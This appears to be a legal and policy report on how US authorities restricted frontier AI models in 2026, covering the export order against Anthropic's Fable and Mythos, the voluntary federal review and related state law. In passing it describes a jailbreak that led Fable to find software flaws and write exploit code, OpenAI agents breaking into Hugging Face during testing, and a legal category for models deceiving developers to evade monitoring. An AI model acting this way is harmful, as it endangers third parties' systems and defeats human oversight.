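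The second requirement would go further than the "all lawful uses" term that Anthropic rejected. A developer can delete a limit from its usage policy and still supply a model that it trained to refuse the same task. Under the draft clause, such a refusal could breach the contract, so the developer would have to supply a version that does not refuse or give up the sale.

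## Whether US export-control law can stop a model

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's Claude models offline worldwide for almost three weeks. It withdrew the order before any court ruled on it, so the order's legality remains unsettled. The department has a good legal argument that it can control copies of a model's weights that leave the country, but a much weaker one that it can control the use of a model that stays on American servers.

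The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter that needs a licence must wait until BIS grants one, so the department has the power to approve those exports.

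### The 18-day shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. The company offered Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which had fewer, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

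Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials about the research, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

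On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to export either model to any country or transfer it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces the letter's main sentence. A foreign person is, broadly, someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, and a wilful violation of the Act can bring up to 20 years in prison.

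Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, although Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans. A developer that had verified its customers' citizenship in advance might have kept serving Americans.

Because Anthropic controlled access to the models, it could withdraw them worldwide within hours, but it couldn't withdraw them only from foreigners. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models, lost access along with everyone else. The shutdown suggests a narrower problem than the one in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, which argues that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods.

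Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and exempted organisations named in an annex from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The exemption did not cover Fable 5.

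Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day. But in July Mythos was still limited to approved US institutions, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, even though Anthropic no longer needed a licence to share it. The company said it was coordinating with the government on wider access.

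In withdrawing the licence requirement, Lutnick relied on Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that he set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm represented a customer that sued over the order, but its description of the letter matches the published extracts.

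### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's account publicly. He said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused and the order was a last resort (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Lutnick's letter instead cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models.

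Anthropic said the technique was narrow and exposed only routine defensive work. In the company's tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

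If those tests were right, withdrawing Fable kept very little from attackers. The government's better argument was that someone who had found one way around Fable's safeguards might find a more serious one. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos, which could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than almost any human expert, so only the safeguards kept this ability from the public.

However, Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's new filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The fix was useful, but the original weakness does not seem to have justified a worldwide shutdown.

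### The legal basis for the letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The department uses these letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for specified exports, starting immediately. It had used them fairly regularly to control exports of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the letters normally concern dealings with specific parties and stay private, and it calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

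Lutnick cited two provisions, one in the regulations and one in the 2018 Act. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, will obtain an item. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

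The rule on military intelligence allows BIS to act quickly by letter, but a ban that covered users in Canada and France is hard to justify under it. The government could argue that the rule also covers diversion, since a user in a friendly country could pass the model's answers to a hostile one. But the same is true of almost any export, and the rule refers to "specific" exports. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for its concern, but it knows of no precedent for imposing a licence requirement for every foreign person on that basis.

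The power over emerging technologies is not limited to a list of countries, but it is procedurally harder to use. The Act allows these controls for technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several departments and public comment. In a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two House members from each party asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. They also asked what evidence he had, whether other companies' models had the same ability, what would persuade him to restore access, and who would decide.

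S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS's head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. He denied that the order was based on a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risks itself.

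Kessler's answer works for a letter under the military intelligence rule, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the emerging technology power, because Congress required several departments to take part in identifying the technology before anyone decides how to control it. The military intelligence rule therefore supports the speed of the department's order, and the emerging technology power might support its worldwide reach, but neither clearly supports both.

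### Control over the weights

Even if BIS followed the right procedure, it could control only an "item" that the regulations cover, and only when someone exports or transfers it. The regulations cover "technology", which the Act defines to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls model weights the cleanest fit for these rules because they are the technology itself.

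A control on weights would apply if Anthropic copied them to a data centre abroad or gave them to a foreign company. It could also apply inside the United States because of the deemed export rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person as an export to that person's country. An engineer from India who opened the weights file in San Francisco might need a licence. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model. Lutnick's 26 June exemption for Anthropic's foreign employees removed that problem for Mythos.

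The deemed export rule covers technology and source code (the instructions a programmer writes) but excludes object code (the compiled version). If weights legally resemble object code, showing them to a foreign employee in the United States would not count as a deemed export. Sending them out of the country would still be an export.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, added the weights of the most advanced models to the control list under a new entry, 4E091. Exporting the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have required a licence for every country. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that the rule also covered weights produced abroad with certain American chips. BIS believed at the time that no existing model met the rule's conditions.

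On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule's main requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) notes that a formal notice was still to come. BIS formally removed the entry for weights only in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the regulations therefore still contained a control on frontier weights that the department had chosen not to enforce, although many accounts of the dispute treat the rule as already repealed. That control would have given him clearer authority over copies of Fable, but not over people who only used the model.

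The regulations generally don't apply to technology and software published without limits on further distribution, and the Diffusion Rule expressly excluded published weights. Once a developer has posted a model's weights under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, export controls would probably no longer cover them. The law could therefore restrict a company that keeps its weights secret more than one that publishes them. The department might send a letter imposing a licence requirement before publication, but no court has decided whether a developer could lawfully escape that requirement by publishing anyway.

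### Control over dangerous answers

The department could instead try to control what a model produces. Suppose a foreign user asks for working code to break into a power company's network and the model supplies it. Rozenshtein argues that the answer might count as technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use something the regulations already control, such as cyberattack software.

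This theory avoids the question of whether using a model exposes its weights, because the answer plainly reaches the user. It also fits the government's stated concern better than a general ban does. A developer could comply by blocking controlled answers while still letting a foreign accountant use the model for spreadsheets.

The theory did not fit the June order well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick applied the licence requirement to the two models and did not identify any controlled product that their answers would help someone make. The department would also have to address the fact that the regulations mostly do not cover information that is already public. Anthropic says that other public models could find the kind of vulnerabilities described in the Amazon report.

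A ban on all answers would make sense only if the developer couldn't reliably separate the dangerous ones from the rest. The legal argument then depends on how well the safeguards work, the factual question the government and Anthropic disagreed about.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

A foreign student who uses Fable inside the United States receives an export only if Anthropic has "released" technology or source code to her. Under a rule that BIS issued in 2016, a person must actually learn something about the technology, so merely being able to access it is not a release. A quick look at an item doesn't automatically count either. The student types a question and reads the reply, but she never sees the weights, the source code or the model's design.

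The deemed export rule does not cover people abroad in the same way, so the department would need to show that something controlled had left the country. When a customer abroad uses a model on an American server, the model's reply leaves the country but the weights do not. If a cloud company had copied the weights to a data centre overseas, the export would be that transfer, not each customer's conversation.

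BIS's past advice also favours the developers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that giving someone remote access to cloud services is not an export unless the provider also transfers technology or source code. BIS reasoned that a company selling computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on BIS's website in June.

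The government can argue that a frontier model differs from ordinary cloud software. A company that rents out a server supplies computing power for the customer to use as it chooses, whereas a model such as Claude supplies new information, including code and technical instructions, that the customer may not have been able to produce. This difference supports controls on particular answers, but it doesn't make every conversation with the model a transfer of the model.

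The department's other argument concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a new one. A foreign company could copy much of a model's ability this way without obtaining its weights. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign developers have done this with Claude, so it would be awkward for the company to dismiss the risk.

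Harvard Law Review replies that programmers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with a lot of effort, yet the deemed export rule excludes object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answer a controlled release. The comparison is imperfect because a company can automate distillation on a huge scale, but that justifies a limit on bulk querying much better than a ban on one foreign programmer asking one question.

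Congress has considered filling the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as exports and transfers. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It had not become law by mid-November.

The bill suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked this power. A court would probably treat it as modest evidence, since legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has and a bill passed by one chamber does not change the law. BIS's own conduct is stronger evidence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the bureau had pressed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the statute.

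The regulations as they stood in June probably did not cover ordinary hosted access. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought Lutnick's letter was so badly drafted that it might not have restricted access through a chatbot. Anthropic could have relied on that reading and kept Fable running. But if a court had later disagreed, the company and its managers would have faced the penalties Lutnick had threatened, which may explain why Anthropic complied first and negotiated afterwards.

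### Emergency economic powers

The president could have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 statute that authorizes most US sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the president can block or regulate many transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. The statute wouldn't require the government to show that Anthropic had released any technology, which is the weakest part of the export-control argument.

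The International Emergency Economic Powers Act has an exemption, often called the Berman Amendment, that prevents the president from using the act to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. The export rules have an exception for published software but no equally broad exemption for information. A developer could challenge an order under the act by arguing that a model's written answers are informational materials. The government might reply that the exemption protects only material that already exists, whereas a model writes each answer after the user asks for it. No court has resolved this question for AI models.

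The administration would also need a suitable emergency. Harvard Law Review considers Executive Order 13873, an existing order on information and communications technology, but that order deals with risks from foreign technology entering the United States and depends on identifying particular foreign adversaries. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

The emergency statute may be a better tool than the export rules for banning users linked to one hostile government, because it lets the president regulate a service directly. It would be much harder to use against all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries.

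### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

The only known court challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada, so the order covered them. Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the case.

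According to the complaint, as summarised in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion had a contractual right to use Fable. That right could have supported a claim against Anthropic, depending on the contract's terms on government orders, but it could not override the licence requirement. Legion therefore argued that the government had exceeded its powers under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers statute, and asked the court to set the order aside. It also planned to seek an injunction while the case continued.

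The case would have been hard to win. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which people normally use to challenge a federal agency's reasoning or procedures. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that the department had no legal authority to issue it, but courts rarely accept the second argument. Legion's best argument would have been that hosted access is not an export, because then the department would have had nothing to regulate.

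The court never considered these arguments. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms that Legion dropped its suit after Anthropic restored access. The government can therefore send another company a similar letter, and that company will have no ruling from this case to rely on.

A developer might still sue, but it would have to weigh the chance of winning against weeks without the model and the possible loss of government goodwill. The June order lasted 18 days, and even an urgent case can easily take longer if the losing side appeals.

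### How the department has used its powers since

According to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the July hearing that BIS could restrict other companies' models too if those companies didn't follow the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409. The department doesn't normally publish "is informed" letters, so outsiders might not learn of another one unless its recipient disclosed it or a model suddenly disappeared. Nothing about the June order appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules.

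BIS has extended its controls on remote access with a rule that covers chips but not models. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. If a data centre already has the chips and later starts serving such companies, its operator also needs permission.

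The rule departs from the 2009 advice that selling computing capacity is not an export. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the statutory authority for the whole rule, given that Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act. Still, BIS has a better argument here than it had against Fable, because it is attaching conditions to the use of a controlled chip that an American company has physically shipped abroad. BIS treats a switch to a prohibited use as a new transfer of the chip. By contrast, when a customer in Toronto uses a model running in Virginia, there may be no exported item for BIS to attach a condition to.

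The chip rule could still stop a model indirectly. A Chinese developer that trains or serves its model on rented American chips in Malaysia could lose its computing power if the data centre can't get a licence. A developer with enough chips of its own, or chips that the American rules don't cover, could continue.

The department has no specific listing for frontier weights now that the Diffusion Rule entry is gone, but it could create one through an ordinary rule. Mayer Brown also suggests 0Y521, a temporary classification that BIS can use for sensitive items that aren't yet on the control list. A public listing could name the capabilities or technical thresholds that trigger a licence requirement, and it would apply to every developer whose model met them. BIS would still have to establish that hosted access is an export before it could apply the listing to ordinary users.

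## When a voluntary federal review works as an approval

Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary federal review of new AI models and gives officials no power to block a release. Yet OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to the general public only after the administration had reportedly agreed. If developers are afraid to refuse officials, those officials may gain the power to approve models in practice without having it in law.

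### The text of the order

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. IT Pro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reports that officials had considered asking for models 90 days before public release. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, Trump called off a first signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set the period at up to 30 days.

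The review applies to "covered frontier models". The order leaves agencies to define that term by building classified tests for advanced cyber capabilities and deciding how capable a model must be to count as covered. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had unremarkable hacking skills would apparently fall outside the review. The threshold is also classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A developer may therefore have to ask whether its model is covered.

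A developer that takes part gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer also works with officials to choose those partners. The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, though news reports often describe it as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how much longer the public might wait.

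| Who | Role under the order |
|---|---|
| Treasury Department, National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Design the tests and the voluntary framework |
| Director of the NSA | Determines what counts as a covered frontier model |
| National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department's standards institute | Advise the agencies designing the review |
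| Developer | Chooses whether to take part and when to release |

Nobody in the voluntary review passes or fails a model. Axios' *Scoop* (12 June 2026) reports that David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, secured the order's clause ruling out mandatory licensing or preclearance because he thought licensing would favour the biggest companies.

The clause stops officials from citing this section as the legal basis for a licence requirement. It doesn't remove powers that Congress has given them elsewhere, which another section expressly preserves. The Commerce Department could therefore issue its export order against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the text. The order containing the clause also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer couldn't sue under it merely because officials kept a model for 45 days.

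### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Before the review framework existed, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. On 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which asked OpenAI to release the model first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Under the order, the heads of both offices only advise on the review. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

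OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. The company said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shared the participants' identities with the government. In an earlier memo to staff, quoted by KEYT, Altman described the government as approving access "customer by customer". If officials approved each customer, they could keep one out, whereas merely being told who was taking part would have left the choice to OpenAI. Altman's version is probably closer to what happened, since Axios' source also spoke of government-approved partners.

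Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone that day. The administration reportedly gave the go-ahead for a broad launch on 8 July.

OpenAI said it had accepted the limit because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". This suggests the company expected a refusal to cause more delay, since launching without the limit would otherwise have been quicker. OpenAI's tests had also found that GPT-5.6 could identify flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and build parts of an attack, though it didn't complete one on its own. The company cited uncertainty about how people might use these abilities as another reason for a phased release. Axios' source also said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

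### Who chooses the trusted partners?

By July the government was reportedly also influencing programmes that developers had set up themselves. Anthropic had given its Mythos model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. CNBC reported on 17 July that the administration was now dictating who could have access. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report and links the change to a government programme called Gold Eagle.

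A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, telling reporters that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026). This matches the order, which provides only for the government and developers to "collaborate" on choosing partners, but it is harder to reconcile with Altman's memo. Companies may not consider the officials' advice optional, even if the officials do.

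The choice of partners has commercial consequences as well as security ones. A bank with early access to a model that finds software flaws can repair its systems before criminals get a similar tool. It can also start building products before its competitors. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America.

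### A framework that companies could read but not copy

The administration finished the framework by 3 August and presented it to companies at the White House the next day. The companies that attended, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). They had seen a draft and sent back changes. But officials wouldn't let them scan or photograph the final version, so they had to rely largely on memory, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September.

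Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people at those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the August presentation, reported these terms:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition.
- During the 30-day review, companies keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it.
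- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
- Nothing in the framework restricts open models once developers have released them.

If the limit on employees covers the developer's own researchers, a company that joins the review also gives up some internal deployment for up to a month. However, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. A review at that stage would not have caught the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during testing.

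The framework's omission of open-weight models is a larger gap. The government gets an early look at hosted models, which their developers could still shut down, but has no comparable arrangement for open-weight models, whose release no one can reverse. Officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

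The administration has not announced such a change, and no official version of the framework had appeared by early December. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in mid-October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The question about sharing had become more pressing in September, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. It is unclear whether the framework was the reason.

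OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review, and Altman called the process "productive". Outsiders know about the review because Altman chose to mention it. According to CBS News, neither the government nor a developer has to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place. The Commerce Department's testing centre could have provided some of this information, but it has stopped publishing its research. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

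The order classifies the tests and threshold, but it doesn't require officials to keep the rest of the framework secret. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked for the framework to be published, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026), several senators warned that uncertainty about access could lead customers to keep American models out of important work and turn to Chinese ones.

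### Is it a licence in all but name?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration now does what a licensing authority would do. He says it sets the standard a model must meet, decides who can have the model early and tells the company when it may launch. He accepts that no single step created a licence requirement but argues that the steps together amount to one.

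Conner mainly worries that officials could abuse this power without anyone finding out. In Conner's hypothetical examples, officials give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or delay one company's model to help a competitor. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to provide a temporary power to do so, with public disclosure and court review.

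Others read the order as a way for the government to learn early about models' dangerous abilities. George Ng, a technology executive quoted in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, thought the order would do this without creating an approval regime. The head of the Business Software Alliance, which represents large software companies, welcomed the order's voluntary approach. On this view, a developer can refuse to submit a model, or submit it and ignore the government's advice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the possibility that major developers will decline as a weakness of the review, which would make little sense if they needed permission.

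Under a true licensing system, OpenAI would have broken the law by launching GPT-5.6 without approval. A licence would also have given it some protection. Federal law usually requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before withdrawing the licence, except in cases of wilful violation or urgent threats to public safety. The voluntary review offers no such protection. Anthropic had previewed Fable 5 for the government and worked with officials to reduce its risks, as HSF Kramer (2026) points out, but still received the export order three days after release.

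### What happens to a company that says no?

No developer is publicly known to have refused to submit a covered model since the administration finished the framework. The closest example is Anthropic's dispute over Fable in June, which concerned a request to fix or withdraw a model already on the market.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick took part in tense calls with Anthropic before the export order. A senior White House official later told Politico that officials had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate, according to IAPP. The Treasury and the National Cyber Director also helped design the voluntary review. A developer deciding whether to refuse a request under that review would know that the same offices were involved when Anthropic's refusal led to an export order.

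Officials first suggested that Anthropic was a special case. One blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with its model, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Another said there was no plan to extend the controls to other AI companies, according to Digital Today. But Kessler's warning to the House in July applied to any company that didn't follow the voluntary review. A developer would have good reason to give his warning more weight, because it was later, more specific and on the record.

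Even if the export rules don't cover hosted access, a developer could lose weeks of sales before a court said so. The administration could also buy less from the company or exclude it from trusted-partner programmes.

Officials may not always be willing to go that far. Sacks supported the action against Anthropic. But after the GPT-5.6 request, he warned that the United States would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A developer that expected the administration to back down might take the risk and launch.

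Conner's description therefore fits the few American companies whose closed models are powerful enough to worry officials, if those companies take the threat seriously. It doesn't fit open-weight developers, which the framework leaves out, or Chinese developers. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the review depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

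### Why informal approval is hard to challenge

When Legion LegalTech sued over the June export order, it could point to a signed letter that cited legal provisions. A customer kept out of the GPT-5.6 preview had no published decision to challenge and no official explanation of why OpenAI couldn't serve it.

People usually challenge federal decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court held that the Act normally lets courts review only decisions that are final and have legal consequences. The government would argue that a request has no legal consequences, because the developer can refuse. A court would also need a record of the officials' reasons to judge whether they had acted arbitrarily or treated two competitors differently.

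It may be unclear whom to sue. The president is not an agency under the Act, and a White House office may not be one either if it only advises the president. When several offices review a model and none issues a decision, each can say that another was responsible.

Lawyers call this kind of informal government pressure "jawboning". Officials may persuade a company, even forcefully, but the First Amendment forbids them to threaten punishment to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded the distributor that it could recommend prosecution. Police then visited the distributor. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers because the commission had in practice created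 a system of censorship.

The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). It unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue a claim that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the group because of its gun-rights advocacy. The regulator's power over the insurers, what she said to them and how they reacted helped show whether she had threatened them. An AI developer could point to the Commerce Department's power over exports, Kessler's warning and the recent action against Anthropic as evidence of a threat.

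A developer would still have to show that the government was suppressing speech. Courts haven't settled whether releasing a model counts as speech, and officials would say they were worried about GPT-5.6's hacking abilities rather than its opinions. A developer would have a much better case if officials required changes to a model's political answers before release.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it can be for third parties to sue over government pressure on a company. Two states and several social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts. The Supreme Court ruled that they couldn't sue because they hadn't shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own rules, had caused the removals or would probably cause more. A customer excluded from GPT-5.6 would face a similar problem, because OpenAI gave its own safety reasons for a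 phased release.

OpenAI could more easily prove what officials had asked for, but it had agreed to their request. To win, it would have to show that it agreed because of a threat. It would also be suing an administration whose cooperation it wanted for its next model.

The restriction on GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks, probably too short for a court to reach a final decision. Once a model is on general release, the government can argue there is nothing left for a court to decide. Courts can still hear a short dispute if it is likely to happen again to the same party, but an excluded customer would have to show that it expected to be shut out of another model. The customer could use Altman's memo as evidence of how the government handled GPT-5.6. If a developer says nothing about the government's role, its customers may never know there was a decision to challenge.

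## What state, EU and Chinese law allow

Of the jurisdictions covered here, only China normally requires a company to get official clearance before it offers a new AI model to the public. In the EU a developer can launch without permission, but the European Commission can later require it to restrict or withdraw the model. California and New York make the largest developers publish safety rules and follow them, and can fine those that don't.

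### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it reviews its safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be of a type listed in the law, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

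No state official approves the framework or the release of a model, but the developer must follow the framework it has published. For example, California law doesn't require outside experts to test models with advanced biological skills before launch. But if a company promises this test in its framework and then skips it, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can bring these cases.

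A developer can avoid much of this risk by promising little. It can also change a promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The California Legislature seems to have accepted this limitation. *California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that the legislature intended to create more transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

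Vague promises are also hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. To rule on the allegation, a court would first have to decide what OpenAI had promised.

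A $1 million penalty is small next to the cost of developing a frontier model, so a fine alone is unlikely to deter a valuable release. An injunction would matter more. SB 53's penalty provisions don't mention injunctions, but California's unfair competition law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop unlawful business practices. The attorney general could argue that breaking a published framework is such a practice, though this argument is untested.

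The duty to report critical safety incidents, with its deadlines of 15 days or 24 hours, is narrower than it sounds. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

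The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if it met the last description.

### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than SB 53. It would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what the developer had promised. Developers still wouldn't have needed approval to deploy.

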